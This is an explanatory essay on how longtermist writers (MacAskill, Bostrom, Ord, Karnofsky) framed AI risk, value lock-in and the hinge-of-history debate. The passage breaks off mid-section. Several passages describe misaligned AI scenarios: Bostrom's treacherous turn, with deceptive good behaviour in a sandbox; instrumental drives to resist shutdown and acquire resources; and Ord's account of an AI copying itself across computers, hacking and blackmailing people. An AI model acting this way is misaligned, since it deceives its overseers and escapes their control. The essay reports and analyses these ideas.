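# How longtermist writing on the long-run future framed AI, before and after the capability jump of 2022–2023

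## What longtermism is, and two ways AI could shape the long-run future

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. The Scottish philosopher William MacAskill proposed the word in October 2017 for a cluster of concerns that had no name. He later settled on "a key moral priority" rather than "the key moral priority", partly because he expected the bolder claim, which philosophers call strong longtermism, to meet a lot of resistance. Both versions developed within effective altruism (EA), a movement co-founded by MacAskill that tries to find and act on the most effective ways of doing good.

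Artificial intelligence is a major topic in longtermist writing, but longtermist writers have disagreed about why it matters. Some fear above all that humans will lose control of AI systems, while others worry at least as much about what people will do with systems that obey them.

A few writers come up repeatedly. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, introduced the idea of existential risk and wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), about AI systems far more capable than people. Toby Ord, also an Oxford philosopher, wrote *The Precipice* (2020), about the risks that could destroy humanity's prospects. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *The Precipice*, he called himself really optimistic about the future if humanity survives those risks. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* came out in August 2022 and brought longtermism to a mass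 audience. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, reviewed it in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, and Kelsey Piper, a journalist then at Vox, reviewed it for the magazine *Asterisk*. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, summarized predictions about AI by the forecasting group Samotsvety, and Future Matters, a newsletter on longtermism, featured his summary in 2022.

### The argument in three steps

MacAskill's case for longtermism has three premises: future people count, there could be lots of them, and we can make their lives go better. This list comes from *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future* (Plant, 2023), a critical review by a philosopher at Oxford.

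MacAskill supports the first premise with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A hiker drops glass on a trail, and a child later cuts herself on it. The harm is the same whether the child comes by next week or in a hundred years, so distance in time should matter no more than distance in space. In a 2022 newspaper essay, MacAskill made a similar point by asking readers to imagine that they were going to live every future life, and to consider what they would then want people to do today.

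The second premise is mostly arithmetic. In the Astral Codex Ten review, Alexander repeats the book's calculation that if the population stays at its present size and humanity lasts another 500 million years, about 50 quadrillion people are still to come.

The first premise has opponents. Plant objects that people in the far future are hypothetical, since whether they exist depends on what we do. He also argues that a policy enacted now changes which people are later born, so it replaces some future people with others and makes none of them better off. MacAskill responds with a version of the total view, on which an outcome is better the more wellbeing it contains, whoever enjoys it. The third premise draws the most dispute, because a reader can accept MacAskill's response and still doubt that anyone alive today can predictably improve the world a million years from now. In Forethought's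 *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill counts among the most common objections to trying to make the future better the claim that the effects of our actions "wash out" over a long enough time.

His book gives a rough formula for testing such doubts. The long-run value of bringing about a state of affairs is its significance (how good it is, on average, while it lasts) multiplied by its persistence (how long it lasts) and its contingency (whether, and for how long, it would have come about anyway). The longest worked example in the book is the abolition of slavery. Plant supposes, generously in his view, that the early abolitionists brought abolition forward by 300 years. That would be a magnificent achievement, but 300 years is only 0.03 per cent of the million years in the book's subtitle. He himself guesses that if one person doesn't have an idea like this, someone else will within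 decades. If the best historical case had so small an effect, longtermists need a reason to think the present offers chances the past did not.

AI is a large part of their answer. Many of them expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can do, and they think it could give a person, a state or the AI itself the means to make one outcome last. Plant replies that people always think their own time is special, and that the appeal to AGI sounds like special pleading. This seems a fair reply to the bare claim that our century is unusual, but it has less force against a specific account of how an effect could become permanent. The rest of the vocabulary is used to give such an account.

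### Existential risk and trajectory change

The clearest example of a permanent effect is extinction. Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills nine of the world's ten billion people, and a war that kills all ten. The difference in deaths is larger between the first two cases, but Parfit held that the greater loss is between the second and the third, because killing the last billion also prevents all future generations from existing.

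Existential risk is a wider idea that covers extinction and any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, an essay on the EA Forum, traces the term to a 2002 paper in which Bostrom included outcomes that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life originating on Earth. Ord speaks more simply of the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and he sorts catastrophes by what remains afterwards: no humans, no civilisation and no way of rebuilding one, or "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* points out that other animals and the successors of Homo sapiens also matter on his account.

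A trajectory change is a lasting change in how good the future is, given that civilisation survives. Some trajectory changes are also existential catastrophes. A permanent global tyranny, for example, is a trajectory change for the worse and an existential catastrophe in Ord's third sense. A lasting change that made the future ten per cent better or worse would be only a trajectory change, since most of humanity's potential would remain. Longtermists disagree about whether such smaller changes deserve as much effort as preventing catastrophe.

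### Who controls the future, and whose values govern it

AI could change the long-run future by two routes, and arguments about it go wrong when they run the two together.

One way AI could shape the long-run future is through misaligned AI takeover, in which AI systems with goals their makers did not intend gain control of the future from humans. For example, a company might train an AI system to run its research, and training might leave the system with a goal nobody at the company chose. The system could then gather money, computers and influence until no human could switch it off. Alignment work aims to prevent this by making AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. In the best-known version, from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a single system quickly outgrows the combined abilities of humanity, but later authors have also described slower takeovers and takeovers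 by many systems at once. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for policymakers, uses the broader term "loss of control" for any scenario in which AI systems operate outside everyone's control with no clear path back. It also describes passive loss of control, in which people gradually lose control by handing over so many decisions to AI, without any system seizing it.

The other route is through value lock-in, a state in which one set of values comes to govern the future and stays in place for a very long time. This could happen even if humans never lose control. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AGI in the 1950s to imitate him very closely, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. Stalin would not have needed an heir, and no later generation of officials would have come up with ideas of its own. MacAskill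 thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if outsiders did not interfere.

MacAskill takes a precise definition of global value lock-in from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Lock-in happens at a given moment if many different values might have prevailed among powerful actors before it, but only a much smaller set has any real chance after it. Society can still change after lock-in, and the winning values may even include rules for their own revision. Lock-in differs only in degree from an ordinary event with long consequences, because the definition depends on how much the uncertainty about which values will prevail shrinks.

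A successful AI takeover would probably also be a lock-in, because the AI would presumably go on to run the world by its own goals. For the same reason, Alexander reports, MacAskill's book does not quite treat takeover as extinction, since the AI would still be there even though humans may be gone. The Forethought essay points out that someone who cares about the very long run and wants to prevent takeover therefore cannot argue merely that some civilisation is better than none, since there would be a civilisation after a takeover too. They have to hold that the AI's civilisation would be worse than ours. MacAskill suspects that most readers do hold this. He then asks why they should feel entitled to judge that comparison but not, say, the comparison between a century that ends with the United States dominant and one that ends with China dominant.

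He considers the reply that human societies resemble one another far more than any of them resembles a civilisation of machines with arbitrary goals. He answers that human-run futures may still differ enormously in how good they are. The disagreement is largely about how much they differ, and nobody has a way of measuring that.

### Why alignment does not settle the matter

Lock-in can happen even when alignment succeeds, so an aligned AI isn't necessarily a safe one. MacAskill describes how in the Forethought essay, following Finnveden and his colleagues. A dominant power writes a constitution that it wants to last forever. It aligns an AGI so that the AGI understands the constitution and has enforcement as its goal. It then gives the AGI the means to enforce it, either by letting it run the country or by building every military and police system to obey the constitution and to watch for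 anyone trying to build systems that would not. It stores copies of the AGI in several places in case some are destroyed. Because AI systems may drift as they learn, it also periodically reloads the original to check whether its successors still hold to the goal. MacAskill compares this last step to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means.

The machines in this scheme work as instructed throughout. The same engineering could permanently enforce a constitution that protects free inquiry or one that enslaves half the population. The scheme depends on good alignment, because a ruler could not use the AGI this way without trusting it to keep its goal. Progress in alignment therefore makes AI takeover less likely but makes deliberate lock-in easier, unless something else prevents it.

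Part of the confusion comes from the word "misalignment". The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as conflict with human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. By this definition, Stalin's copies would be aligned with Stalin and badly misaligned with nearly everyone else in the Soviet Union. A reader may prefer the wider usage, in which no AI that serves a tyrant counts as aligned. The practical problem remains under either usage, because a technique for making an AI follow somebody's intentions does not determine whose intentions it should follow.

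The Stalin case is an example of what later writing calls AI-enabled human takeover, in which a person or small group uses AI to seize lasting power. Lock-in can also happen without a takeover. MacAskill imagines a society that can choose the preferences of the new minds it creates, whether artificial or biological, and gives each generation the moral opinions of the last, so moral progress stops.

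How likely any of this is remains uncertain. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias), the economist Robin Hanson notes that immortality does not make values stable. Firms and cities can long outlive their founders, but their values often change, and software that never dies still gets rewritten. Periodically returning to a stored original is meant to correct such drift, but no one has tried it with a system remotely like an AGI.

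### The capability jump and the question it raises

The capability jump of 2022–2023 consists of two OpenAI releases: the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4, a considerably stronger model, in March 2023. *What We Owe the Future* came out three months before ChatGPT. In August 2023, Plant wrote that AGI seemed "a very present concern" now that GPT-4 had been released.

Releases like these most directly affect timelines, the estimates of when AGI or transformative AI will arrive. (Transformative AI, or TAI, is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.) Forecasters usually state timelines as credences, the probabilities they assign to claims. In 2022 Alexander cited a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and 50 per cent by 2052. The speed of progress after that point also matters. An intelligence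 explosion is a very rapid rise in AI capabilities once AI does the work of AI researchers. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, from 2025, MacAskill put his credence that one would start within ten years at over one in three.

Both before and after the jump, longtermists wrote about two possibilities: that humans might use AI to fix their values in place, and that AI might take over. Bostrom in 2014 and Ord in 2020 had already put takeover at the centre of what they wrote about AI, and the 2025 article with MacAskill's one-in-three figure is about how values and power could persist, much as his book was. The common account that the jump moved longtermists from the first concern to the second is therefore only partly right. MacAskill did tell the podcast of 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation he co-founded, that he now works on "AGI preparedness",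 which takes seriously the prospect of human-level AI within a few years. But this may reflect a belief that AI will arrive much sooner, rather than a new view of what is at stake.

Whether the framing changed, for whom, and why are separate questions, and the last will be the hardest to settle. In his Astral Codex Ten review, written before ChatGPT was released, Alexander argued that people did not need longtermism to worry about AI, since unaligned AI might kill them and everyone they knew within their own lifetimes. Lifland replied that one does need it to rank existential risks robustly above other causes. If Alexander is right, shorter timelines give people a reason to talk more about AI and less about the distant future, even if they still believe everything they did before about both. Money and reputation are another possible cause. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had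 become one of the largest funders of longtermist work, went bankrupt in November 2022, less than three weeks before ChatGPT's release.

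## Superintelligence, The Precipice and the hinge-of-history debate, 2014–2021

Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* largely to explain how an AI takeover could happen and how people might prevent it. In *The Precipice*, Ord attributed more than half of the existential risk he expected over the coming century to unaligned AI. MacAskill raised some of the most careful doubts about this picture. In 2019 and 2020 he argued that the present was very unlikely to be as decisive as Bostrom's account required, though he later retreated from the argument.

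### How Bostrom gets from intelligence to takeover

Bostrom's argument starts from two ideas that he set out before the book, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The first is the orthogonality thesis, which is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. In one of his deliberately silly examples, a machine could plan better than any human and have no aim except to make paperclips. If so, being clever would not guarantee that a machine would notice its goal was pointless and pick a better one. But the thesis only concerns which combinations are possible, so someone could accept it and still expect that real AI systems, built by people who want them to be useful, will mostly end up with harmless goals.

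The instrumental convergence thesis suggests that harmless goals are harder to find than one might expect. Bostrom argues that intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, because some things help with almost any project. A paperclip maker makes more paperclips if it keeps running, keeps its present goal, becomes more intelligent and acquires more metal. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom concludes that such an agent would often have reason "to acquire an unlimited amount of physical resources" and, where it could, to eliminate threats to itself and its goal. Humans use a lot of resources and might try to switch the machine off, so it could have reason to act against them without hating them.

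If AI improved slowly, people might notice a bad goal and correct it. So the speed of the transition matters a great deal to the argument. Bostrom treats it as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first human researchers supply nearly all the effort. Once the system can do much of the research itself, every improvement adds to the effort behind the next one, and progress speeds up unless recalcitrance rises at least as fast as the effort. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an essay he wrote before the book, Bostrom suggested that the step from roughly human-level AI to full superintelligence might be "a matter of days rather than years". On this model, a sceptic about fast takeoff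 has to show that recalcitrance rises steeply somewhere around the human level.

A small lead matters more in a fast takeoff. A project six months ahead of its rivals isn't very far ahead if the transition to superintelligence takes twenty years, but if the transition takes a week, the project will finish before they begin. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), MacAskill quotes Bostrom's conclusion that "the first superintelligence might well get a decisive strategic advantage", by which Bostrom means a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete domination of the world. The first superintelligence's goals would then determine what happens to all the resources within reach, on Earth and beyond it.

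Bostrom argues that an AI could pass safety tests while it is weak and turn against people once it is strong, which he calls the treacherous turn. People would shut down or rebuild a weak AI that behaved badly, so an AI that had a dangerous goal and understood its situation would have good reason to cooperate until it was too strong to stop. In his example, people find over the years that smarter systems cause fewer accidents. Eventually a team studies a very advanced AI in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do no damage, and it behaves perfectly. Its behaviour changes only after the team lets it out. Good behaviour in the sandbox is weak evidence of a good goal, because an AI with a dangerous goal is about as likely to behave well there.

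Besides deception, Bostrom discusses perverse instantiation in the book, in which a system does what its programmers literally asked for but not what they meant. An AI with the goal of making people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. Programmers could fix this bug in a weak system, so it would be catastrophic only if the system already had a decisive advantage. This danger therefore also depends on the claims about speed.

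Those claims are the easiest part of the argument to doubt. With a slower takeoff, people would probably encounter many half-competent systems before a fully competent one, and some of those would presumably attempt a treacherous turn too early and get caught. Bostrom wrote about an AI takeover without forecasting one, and he was not very confident about either dates or outcomes. He thought human-level AI had a fairly large chance of arriving by the middle of the century, and he considered both extremely good outcomes and human extinction real possibilities.

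In his papers from this period, MacAskill classifies Bostrom's story, which he attributes to both Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, as "the Value Lock-In view". His reason is that the first superintelligence fixes the future either way, by its own goals or by those of whoever controls it. *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019) notes that those in control "could be everyone, or could be a small group of people". So AI takeover and the locking in of human values, which people now tend to assign to different periods, were two branches of one argument in 2019. Bostrom spent most of his effort on the first because he thought the problem of control had to be solved before people turned to the question of whose values to use.

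### Ord's table of risks

Ord wrote for a wider audience than Bostrom and covered many more dangers, from asteroids to climate change, but he kept the same AI scenario. In *The Precipice*, he starts from the premise that humans run the world because of their mental abilities, including the ability to work together, and that a more capable AI could take this position from them. He thinks it could do this without an army of robots. With internet access, it could leave copies of itself on poorly protected computers, so switching off the original would no longer be enough. It could then get money by hacking and human help through persuasion or blackmail. Ord points out that a few people in history have gone from nothing to controlling a large part of the world with only human-level intelligence.

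*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, an essay on the EA Forum, quotes Ord's explanation for this choice of scenario. He concentrates on an AI "seizing control of the future" because he finds it the most plausible existential risk from AI, and he adds that experts disagree about which AI threat is the greatest. He also warns that the builders of a system may not be trying to align it with human values at all, because they may care more about "winning wars or maximising profits". This worry is broader than technical failure, since a state that builds an AI to win wars might get the AI it wanted.

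Ord then puts numbers on the risks, as rough best guesses about the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years.

| Risk | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All risks together | 1 in 6 |

Ord's estimate for AI is a hundred times his estimate for nuclear war. If one simply subtracts the ten percentage points for AI from the total, about 7 per cent remains, or roughly 1 in 15. That would still be alarming, but it is a very different picture of the century. In a critical review of the book, Fodor (2020) took the size of the total risk to be the basis for Ord's claim that "we stand at a crucial moment in the history of our species". He argued that the two main contributors, engineered pandemics and unaligned AI, are much less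 dangerous than Ord thinks. If Fodor is right, our time may not be very special.

The figure of 1 in 10 is Ord's judgement after weighing the arguments, not a calculation from a model, and he says that new information could easily change it. He also worked at Bostrom's institute and largely adopted Bostrom's scenario, so *Superintelligence* and *The Precipice* should not be counted as independent evidence about the risk from AI. They are better evidence of what longtermists believed, since the table in *The Precipice* (2020) puts AI far ahead of every other risk.

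When Ord presented the book, AI got less attention than its place in the table would suggest. 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an interview of more than three hours, spends about ten minutes on AI and about twenty on climate change. Yet Ord estimates that AI is a hundred times more likely to cause an existential catastrophe. The interviewer may have expected listeners to have more questions about climate change, or the podcast may have already covered AI often enough. A listener could easily have come away thinking that Ord worried about a long list of dangers and that AI was just one of them.

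Ord also lists locked-in dystopia, but gives it no line of its own in the table. He distinguishes three ways a bad world could become permanent. Nobody may want it, but competition may keep everyone from changing it. A small group may want it and force it on everybody else, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Or most people may want it because they have made a moral mistake, such as permanently failing to see some great injustice. The last two are cases of value lock-in, and a small group that used AI to impose such a world would be carrying out an AI-enabled human takeover. These outcomes fit naturally only in Ord's leftover category of other man-made risks, which he put at about 1 in 50, so he thought them several times less likely than an AI getting out of control.

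*The Precipice* became a standard introduction to the subject, and Lifland would later recommend it over MacAskill's own book.

### MacAskill's argument from a very long future

The phrase "hinge of history" comes from Parfit, who believed that the next few centuries would be the most important ever. MacAskill noticed in 2019 that longtermists tended to agree. He guessed that many of those he knew would put the probability that this century is the most influential of all above 30 per cent. He found that odd, because the importance of the long-run future doesn't by itself imply anything about the importance of the present.

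MacAskill defines influence in an unusual way, with a donor's decision in mind. A time is more influential the more expected good someone living then can do by spending a given amount of resources directly rather than investing them. This depends on what people know and on their circumstances. A hunter-gatherer who could have redirected all of human history, but had no way of knowing it, lived at a pivotal time but had very little influence in this sense.

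A lot of money could depend on the answer. At a real return of 5 per cent, a fund grows about 17,000-fold over 200 years. If it also grows one percentage point faster than the world economy, its share of that economy grows sevenfold. A longtermist who cares as much about the year 2220 as about today therefore has a strong reason to save, or to spend on winning over people who will pass the resources on. The best reason not to save would be that the present offers opportunities later generations won't have.

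MacAskill thinks it very unlikely that we are among the most influential people ever, mainly because so many people may be still to come. He starts from the self-sampling assumption, the principle that people should initially reason as if they were a random pick from everyone who will ever live. A Scot who knows nothing else about her sense of humour should give herself 100 chances in 5.4 million of being among the hundred funniest people in Scotland. By the same reasoning, if a hundred trillion people are still to come, the initial chance that any one of us is among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million. If humanity spreads through the galaxy and a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance falls to one in a million trillion. MacAskill compares this to dealing three royal flushes in a row, which has a similar chance of about 3.6 in a million trillion.

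In the 2019 version he had counted centuries rather than people. He capped civilisation's lifespan at a trillion years and gave it a 0.01 per cent chance of lasting that long, which works out to about a million expected centuries. Even with only the earliest tenth as candidates, this century had just one chance in 100,000 of being the hinge.

MacAskill argues that the hinge claim is fishy as well as improbable. Any particular order of a shuffled deck has a chance of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, so improbability alone is no reason for suspicion, but a deck in perfect order suggests that nobody shuffled it. Similarly, if an argument concludes that you live at the most important moment in history, the most likely explanation is that the argument has gone wrong. People have often believed this about their own time. MacAskill quotes Li Si, a Chinese statesman of the third century BC, urging his ruler to conquer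 the other states at once: "This is the one moment in 10,000 ages."

MacAskill measured the evidence needed by its Bayes factor, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. A randomised trial that just reaches statistical significance has a Bayes factor of around 3, and statisticians regard a factor of 100 as decisive. Raising a probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 takes a factor of about 10 million. The case for Bostrom's story consists of informal arguments about events that haven't happened yet, and MacAskill could not see why anyone should give it millions of times the weight of a good experiment. Since Bostrom's story implies that we live at the hinge of history, MacAskill concluded that people who find the hinge claim hard to believe have to reject the story.

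His own credence in 2019 was between 0.1 and 1 per cent, though he said the range "feels very made-up and very unstable". He also thought that a credence of 0.1 per cent might be enough to justify putting significant resources into the work that would matter most if the claim were true. So he was asking how much of their money and effort longtermists should save for later, not telling them to stop working on AI risk.

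### Progress in the past as evidence about the future

MacAskill has another argument, which doesn't depend on the one from priors. People's influence has grown over time, mostly because they have learned more and have had better opportunities, and it should keep growing for the same reasons. He imagines a well-educated European in 1600 who wants to help the distant future, but who believes that witches can summon storms, that mice arise from piles of straw, and that women and people of other religions matter less than Christian men. We would much rather he left his money to us than spent it on his own ideas about improving the world, and MacAskill thinks people in the future will feel the same way about us. The theory of nuclear winter dates from the 1980s, and philosophers only began to take population ethics seriously after Parfit's book of 1984, so it's likely that we are still missing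 ideas of similar importance.

This argument rests on growing knowledge and is distinct from arguments about economic growth, which MacAskill puts on the other side. The world economy has grown unusually fast for about two centuries, and this cannot go on for very long by historical standards. MacAskill considers this the strongest reason to think that the present is special. A civilisation that develops new technologies quickly is more likely to come across the ones that decide its fate. Someone who sees even a 10 per cent chance that the most influential time falls in a period of rapid growth should give at least a 10 per cent chance to its falling within the 10,000 years around us.

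He also grants that humanity still lives on one planet, so a single disaster could destroy it and a small group can reach everybody else. He says this should count as a major update in favour of the hinge claim. But both points make the next few thousand years look special, so they do little to help a donor choose between this century and the next. He adds that rapid change makes long-term plans harder to carry out, which removes an advantage longtermists would otherwise have over everyone else.

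Mogensen criticised both of MacAskill's arguments in *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022) and found his definition of influence ambiguous in ways that matter. But Ord had raised the objection that did the most to show where the disagreement lay three years earlier, in the comments under MacAskill's original post.

### Ord's reply about the prior

Ord agreed that no available evidence could overcome odds as long as MacAskill's, but he thought the odds were wrong. Some important events, such as extinction and permanent value lock-in, can happen only once because they prevent anything similar from happening afterwards. Ord argued that early periods should get a higher chance of such an event than late ones, since it can happen in a late period only if it hasn't happened earlier.

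He illustrated this with Laplace's rule of succession. Suppose an event has the same chance of happening in every century, and we know nothing about that chance. If *n* centuries have passed without the event, the rule gives it a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of happening in the next one. Homo sapiens has been around for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century is about 1 in 2,000, or 1 in 4,000 on a variant of the rule that Ord prefers.

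Ord then measured history in human lives instead of years. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so by this measure the coming century is a large part of history. The chance of a pivotal event rises to 1 in 20, or 1 in 40 on his preferred variant. These estimates, which don't yet take AI into account, are thousands of times higher than MacAskill's.

MacAskill replied that he and Ord were assigning probabilities to different claims. Ord was estimating the chance of a lock-in or an extinction this century, while MacAskill was asking whether people alive now are among the most influential ever. The answer to MacAskill's question could be no even with a lock-in on the way, if nobody today knows how to affect it. MacAskill also showed that Ord's rule gives strange results when applied to this second question. The first person ever to live would have to assign a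 50 per cent chance to being the strongest person of all time, even if she knew that billions of people would follow. If exactly three people were ever going to live, their chances of being the most influential would add up to three quarters, although one of them has to be. The results also depend on whether one starts counting from the first mammals, the first humans or the first computers.

These objections count against applying the rule to every superlative, which Ord said he wouldn't do. He would use it when the total number of people is radically uncertain, or when one event rules out later ones. He also retreated a little, saying that his exact formula was mainly an illustration and that the claim he cared about was that the prior should decline over time. He admitted that, in that case, neither his conclusion nor MacAskill's follows from priors alone.

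Ord also argued that MacAskill's method proves too much, because it seems to make extinction or lock-in in the next century extremely unlikely whatever the evidence. MacAskill clarified in March 2020 that he was only assessing the joint claim that we live at the most influential time and have an enormous future ahead of us. This answers Ord's objection about extinction, since humanity would have no enormous future if it died out this century, but not his objection about lock-in. A civilisation that fixed its values in 2060 could last for a billion years and contain trillions of people, yet under MacAskill's prior, people in 2059 would still conclude that the lock-in was almost certainly not about to happen.

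Other commenters tested both approaches against the past. One pointed out that a prior like MacAskill's would have made it absurdly unlikely for humanity to reach the Moon within roughly its first million years. Another replied that a prior like Ord's would have made it surprising that such things took so long. A third averaged over several simple patterns that influence might follow over time and got about a 2 per cent chance that the most influential moment falls in the next ten centuries, far above MacAskill's starting point and well below Ord's. There seems to be no neutral way to choose among these priors. In his paper, MacAskill moved Ord's proposal to a footnote and called it "a red herring".

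### Karnofsky's most important century

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker with close ties to effective altruism, reached the opposite conclusion from MacAskill. He published his argument in *The Most Important Century*, a series of posts on his blog Cold Takes. He wrote that he had been sceptical for years, for much the same reason as MacAskill, because the claim sounded like a delusion of grandeur.

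Karnofsky came to think that every view of the future is strange. Someone might expect humanity to settle the galaxy, but not for another 100,000 years. On a timeline of the galaxy's history, the difference between this view and Karnofsky's is too small to see. Either way, we would be among the first of an enormous number of people, living just before an empty galaxy fills up. Someone who thinks settlement will never happen has to explain what will stop it for all the time that remains. This answers the charge that only believers in AI have a strange view. But Karnofsky admits it doesn't show that anything decisive will happen in our lifetimes, which is the period MacAskill was asking about.

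Karnofsky's case that this could be the most important century depends on AI. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he gives a chance of more than 10 per cent that transformative AI will arrive by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He means AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to advance science and technology. If it arrives, he sees at least a 50 per cent chance that humans as we know them soon stop being the main force in the world and, if they do, at least a 50 per cent chance that whatever replaces them can build a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Multiplying these by the two-thirds chance of transformative AI by 2100 gives about 33 per cent for the first change this century and about 17 per cent for both, in line with his stated range of 15 to 30 per cent for the most important century "in one sense or another".

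He also addresses the prior. He finds it reasonable to give a 10 per cent chance to humanity's launching a galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 10,000 years, which averages 1 in 1,000 per century. He concedes that this is still about a hundred times too low for his conclusion, though by his own figures the gap is between 150 and 300 times. He therefore accepts a burden of proof, but a much lighter one than MacAskill had in mind.

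Karnofsky supports his case with several reports from Open Philanthropy. One of them estimates when AGI will arrive while using as little information about AI as possible, mainly how long people have been trying to build it and how much effort they have put in. Researchers had been working on it only since 1956, and effort was increasing quickly, so the next few decades would contain a large share of all the work ever done. The report's best guesses for the probability of AGI were 8 per cent by 2036, 13 per cent by 2060 and 20 per cent by 2100. These are well below Karnofsky's own numbers but far above 1 in 100 million. The method resembles Ord's use of Laplace, except that it applies to a technology people are trying to build.

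Karnofsky and MacAskill also use a calculation about growth that they take from Hanson. If the world economy grew by 2 per cent a year for 8,200 years, it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. The galaxy probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so several of today's world economies would have to fit on each atom. MacAskill extends the calculation to 10,000 years and gets 10¹⁹ economies per atom. On Karnofsky's count of atoms the answer should be nearer to 10¹⁶, but the difference doesn't affect the argument. Karnofsky infers that growth must eventually stagnate, collapse or explode, and he takes an explosion seriously because growth has mostly accelerated over the past several thousand years. MacAskill saw signs of a slowdown in the richest countries over the last few decades, and thought humanity might well be confined to Earth for thousands of years more.

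Karnofsky, too, considered both takeover and lock-in. His list of possible successors to humans as the main force in the world includes misaligned AI, and a guest post in the series explains why alignment could be hard. The list also includes digital people, his term for computer simulations of human minds that are as conscious as we are. Whoever ran their world could keep a certain religion or ruler in place for billions of years by programming the world to reset itself whenever that religion or ruler started to lose ground. He later listed lock-in as a weak point of the series because he had said too little about how AI would cause it.

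### Which premise carries the argument

MacAskill regards a credence above 10 per cent in the hinge claim as significant. The table shows how strong the evidence would have to be to raise each starting credence in this debate to 10 per cent.

| Author and claim | Prior | Bayes factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, 2020: being one of the million most influential of a hundred trillion people | 1 in 100 million | about 10 million |
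| MacAskill, 2019: this century is the most influential of 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 10,000 |
| Ord, counting centuries: a pivotal event this century | 1 in 2,000 | about 220 |
| Karnofsky: this century launches a galaxy-wide civilisation | 1 in 1,000 | about 110 |
| Ord, counting lives: a pivotal event this century | 1 in 20 | about 2 |

In the last row, evidence as weak as a single, barely significant trial, with a factor of 3, would be enough. In the top row, the same evidence would raise the probability only to 3 in 100 million. Ord was therefore right that the choice of prior mostly determined the result. MacAskill said he found this helpful because he had assumed that the disagreement was about how convincing people found the arguments for lock-in and extinction risk.

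But the claims in the table differ, and the argument also depends a good deal on moving from one to another. Someone could accept Ord's 5 per cent for a pivotal event and agree with MacAskill that people now have no idea how to influence it. Ord thought most people would agree that if the world were going to end next century, it would hardly be surprising if this century or the next were the most influential one. That seems right, but it assumes that somebody can do something about it. Karnofsky's version also has a gap, because AI could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did without being the last change of that size, in which case some later century might matter more.

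Greg Lewis, a commenter, pointed out to MacAskill that a donor can't reliably leave money to people a million years from now, so for practical purposes the relevant comparison may be with only the next thousand years or so. An even spread over those ten centuries gives this one a 1 in 10 chance of being the most influential, which is at the level MacAskill calls significant. MacAskill counts people and times rather than whole centuries, and he still thinks it unlikely that we are the ones who can do the most good. But over a thousand years, he has to rely on the argument from growing knowledge rather than on astronomical numbers.

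That argument assumes that the better-informed people of the future will be free to use what they know. If an AI, or whoever controls it, locks in the future's course in 2060, a fund for the better-informed people of 2200 will achieve nothing. MacAskill accounts for this by treating the yearly chance of extinction or lock-in as a separate reason to discount the future, outside his measure of influence. This is reasonable, but a donor who accepts everything he says about influence still needs to forecast when such an event might happen, and for most longtermists that is largely a forecast about AI.

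MacAskill and Karnofsky agreed that if Bostrom's story is true, we live at an extraordinarily important time. MacAskill found that conclusion so improbable that he rejected the story, while Karnofsky found something like the story plausible enough to accept the conclusion. MacAskill worried about all the people who would wrongly believe they lived in the most important century. Karnofsky worried that somebody presumably will live in it, and that a rule of thumb like MacAskill's would be dangerous if it reliably led those people to deny it. Neither worry helps much to establish whether we are those people. That requires evidence about AI itself, which was scarce in 2021. Karnofsky admitted that no field of experts was devoted to the question, and the main reports he used came from the organisation he helped to run.

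## What We Owe the Future on AI, 2022

*What We Owe the Future* does not depend on the claim that we live at the most influential time in history, and in 2022 MacAskill still stood by his arguments against that claim. But in the book's full end notes, which he put online, he says there is a very strong case that our time is "enormously influential". One of his main arguments, taken from Karnofsky, is that the world economy can't keep growing at its present rate for long, so we live in an unusual period whatever happens with AI. The book discusses AI mainly in the fourth chapter, on value lock-in, where MacAskill presents it as the technology that could make this period's values last.

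### Significance, persistence and contingency

MacAskill calculates the long-run value of a change by multiplying its significance, persistence and contingency. *The significance, persistence, contingency framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) quantifies contingency as the share of the change's duration that is due to the event itself.

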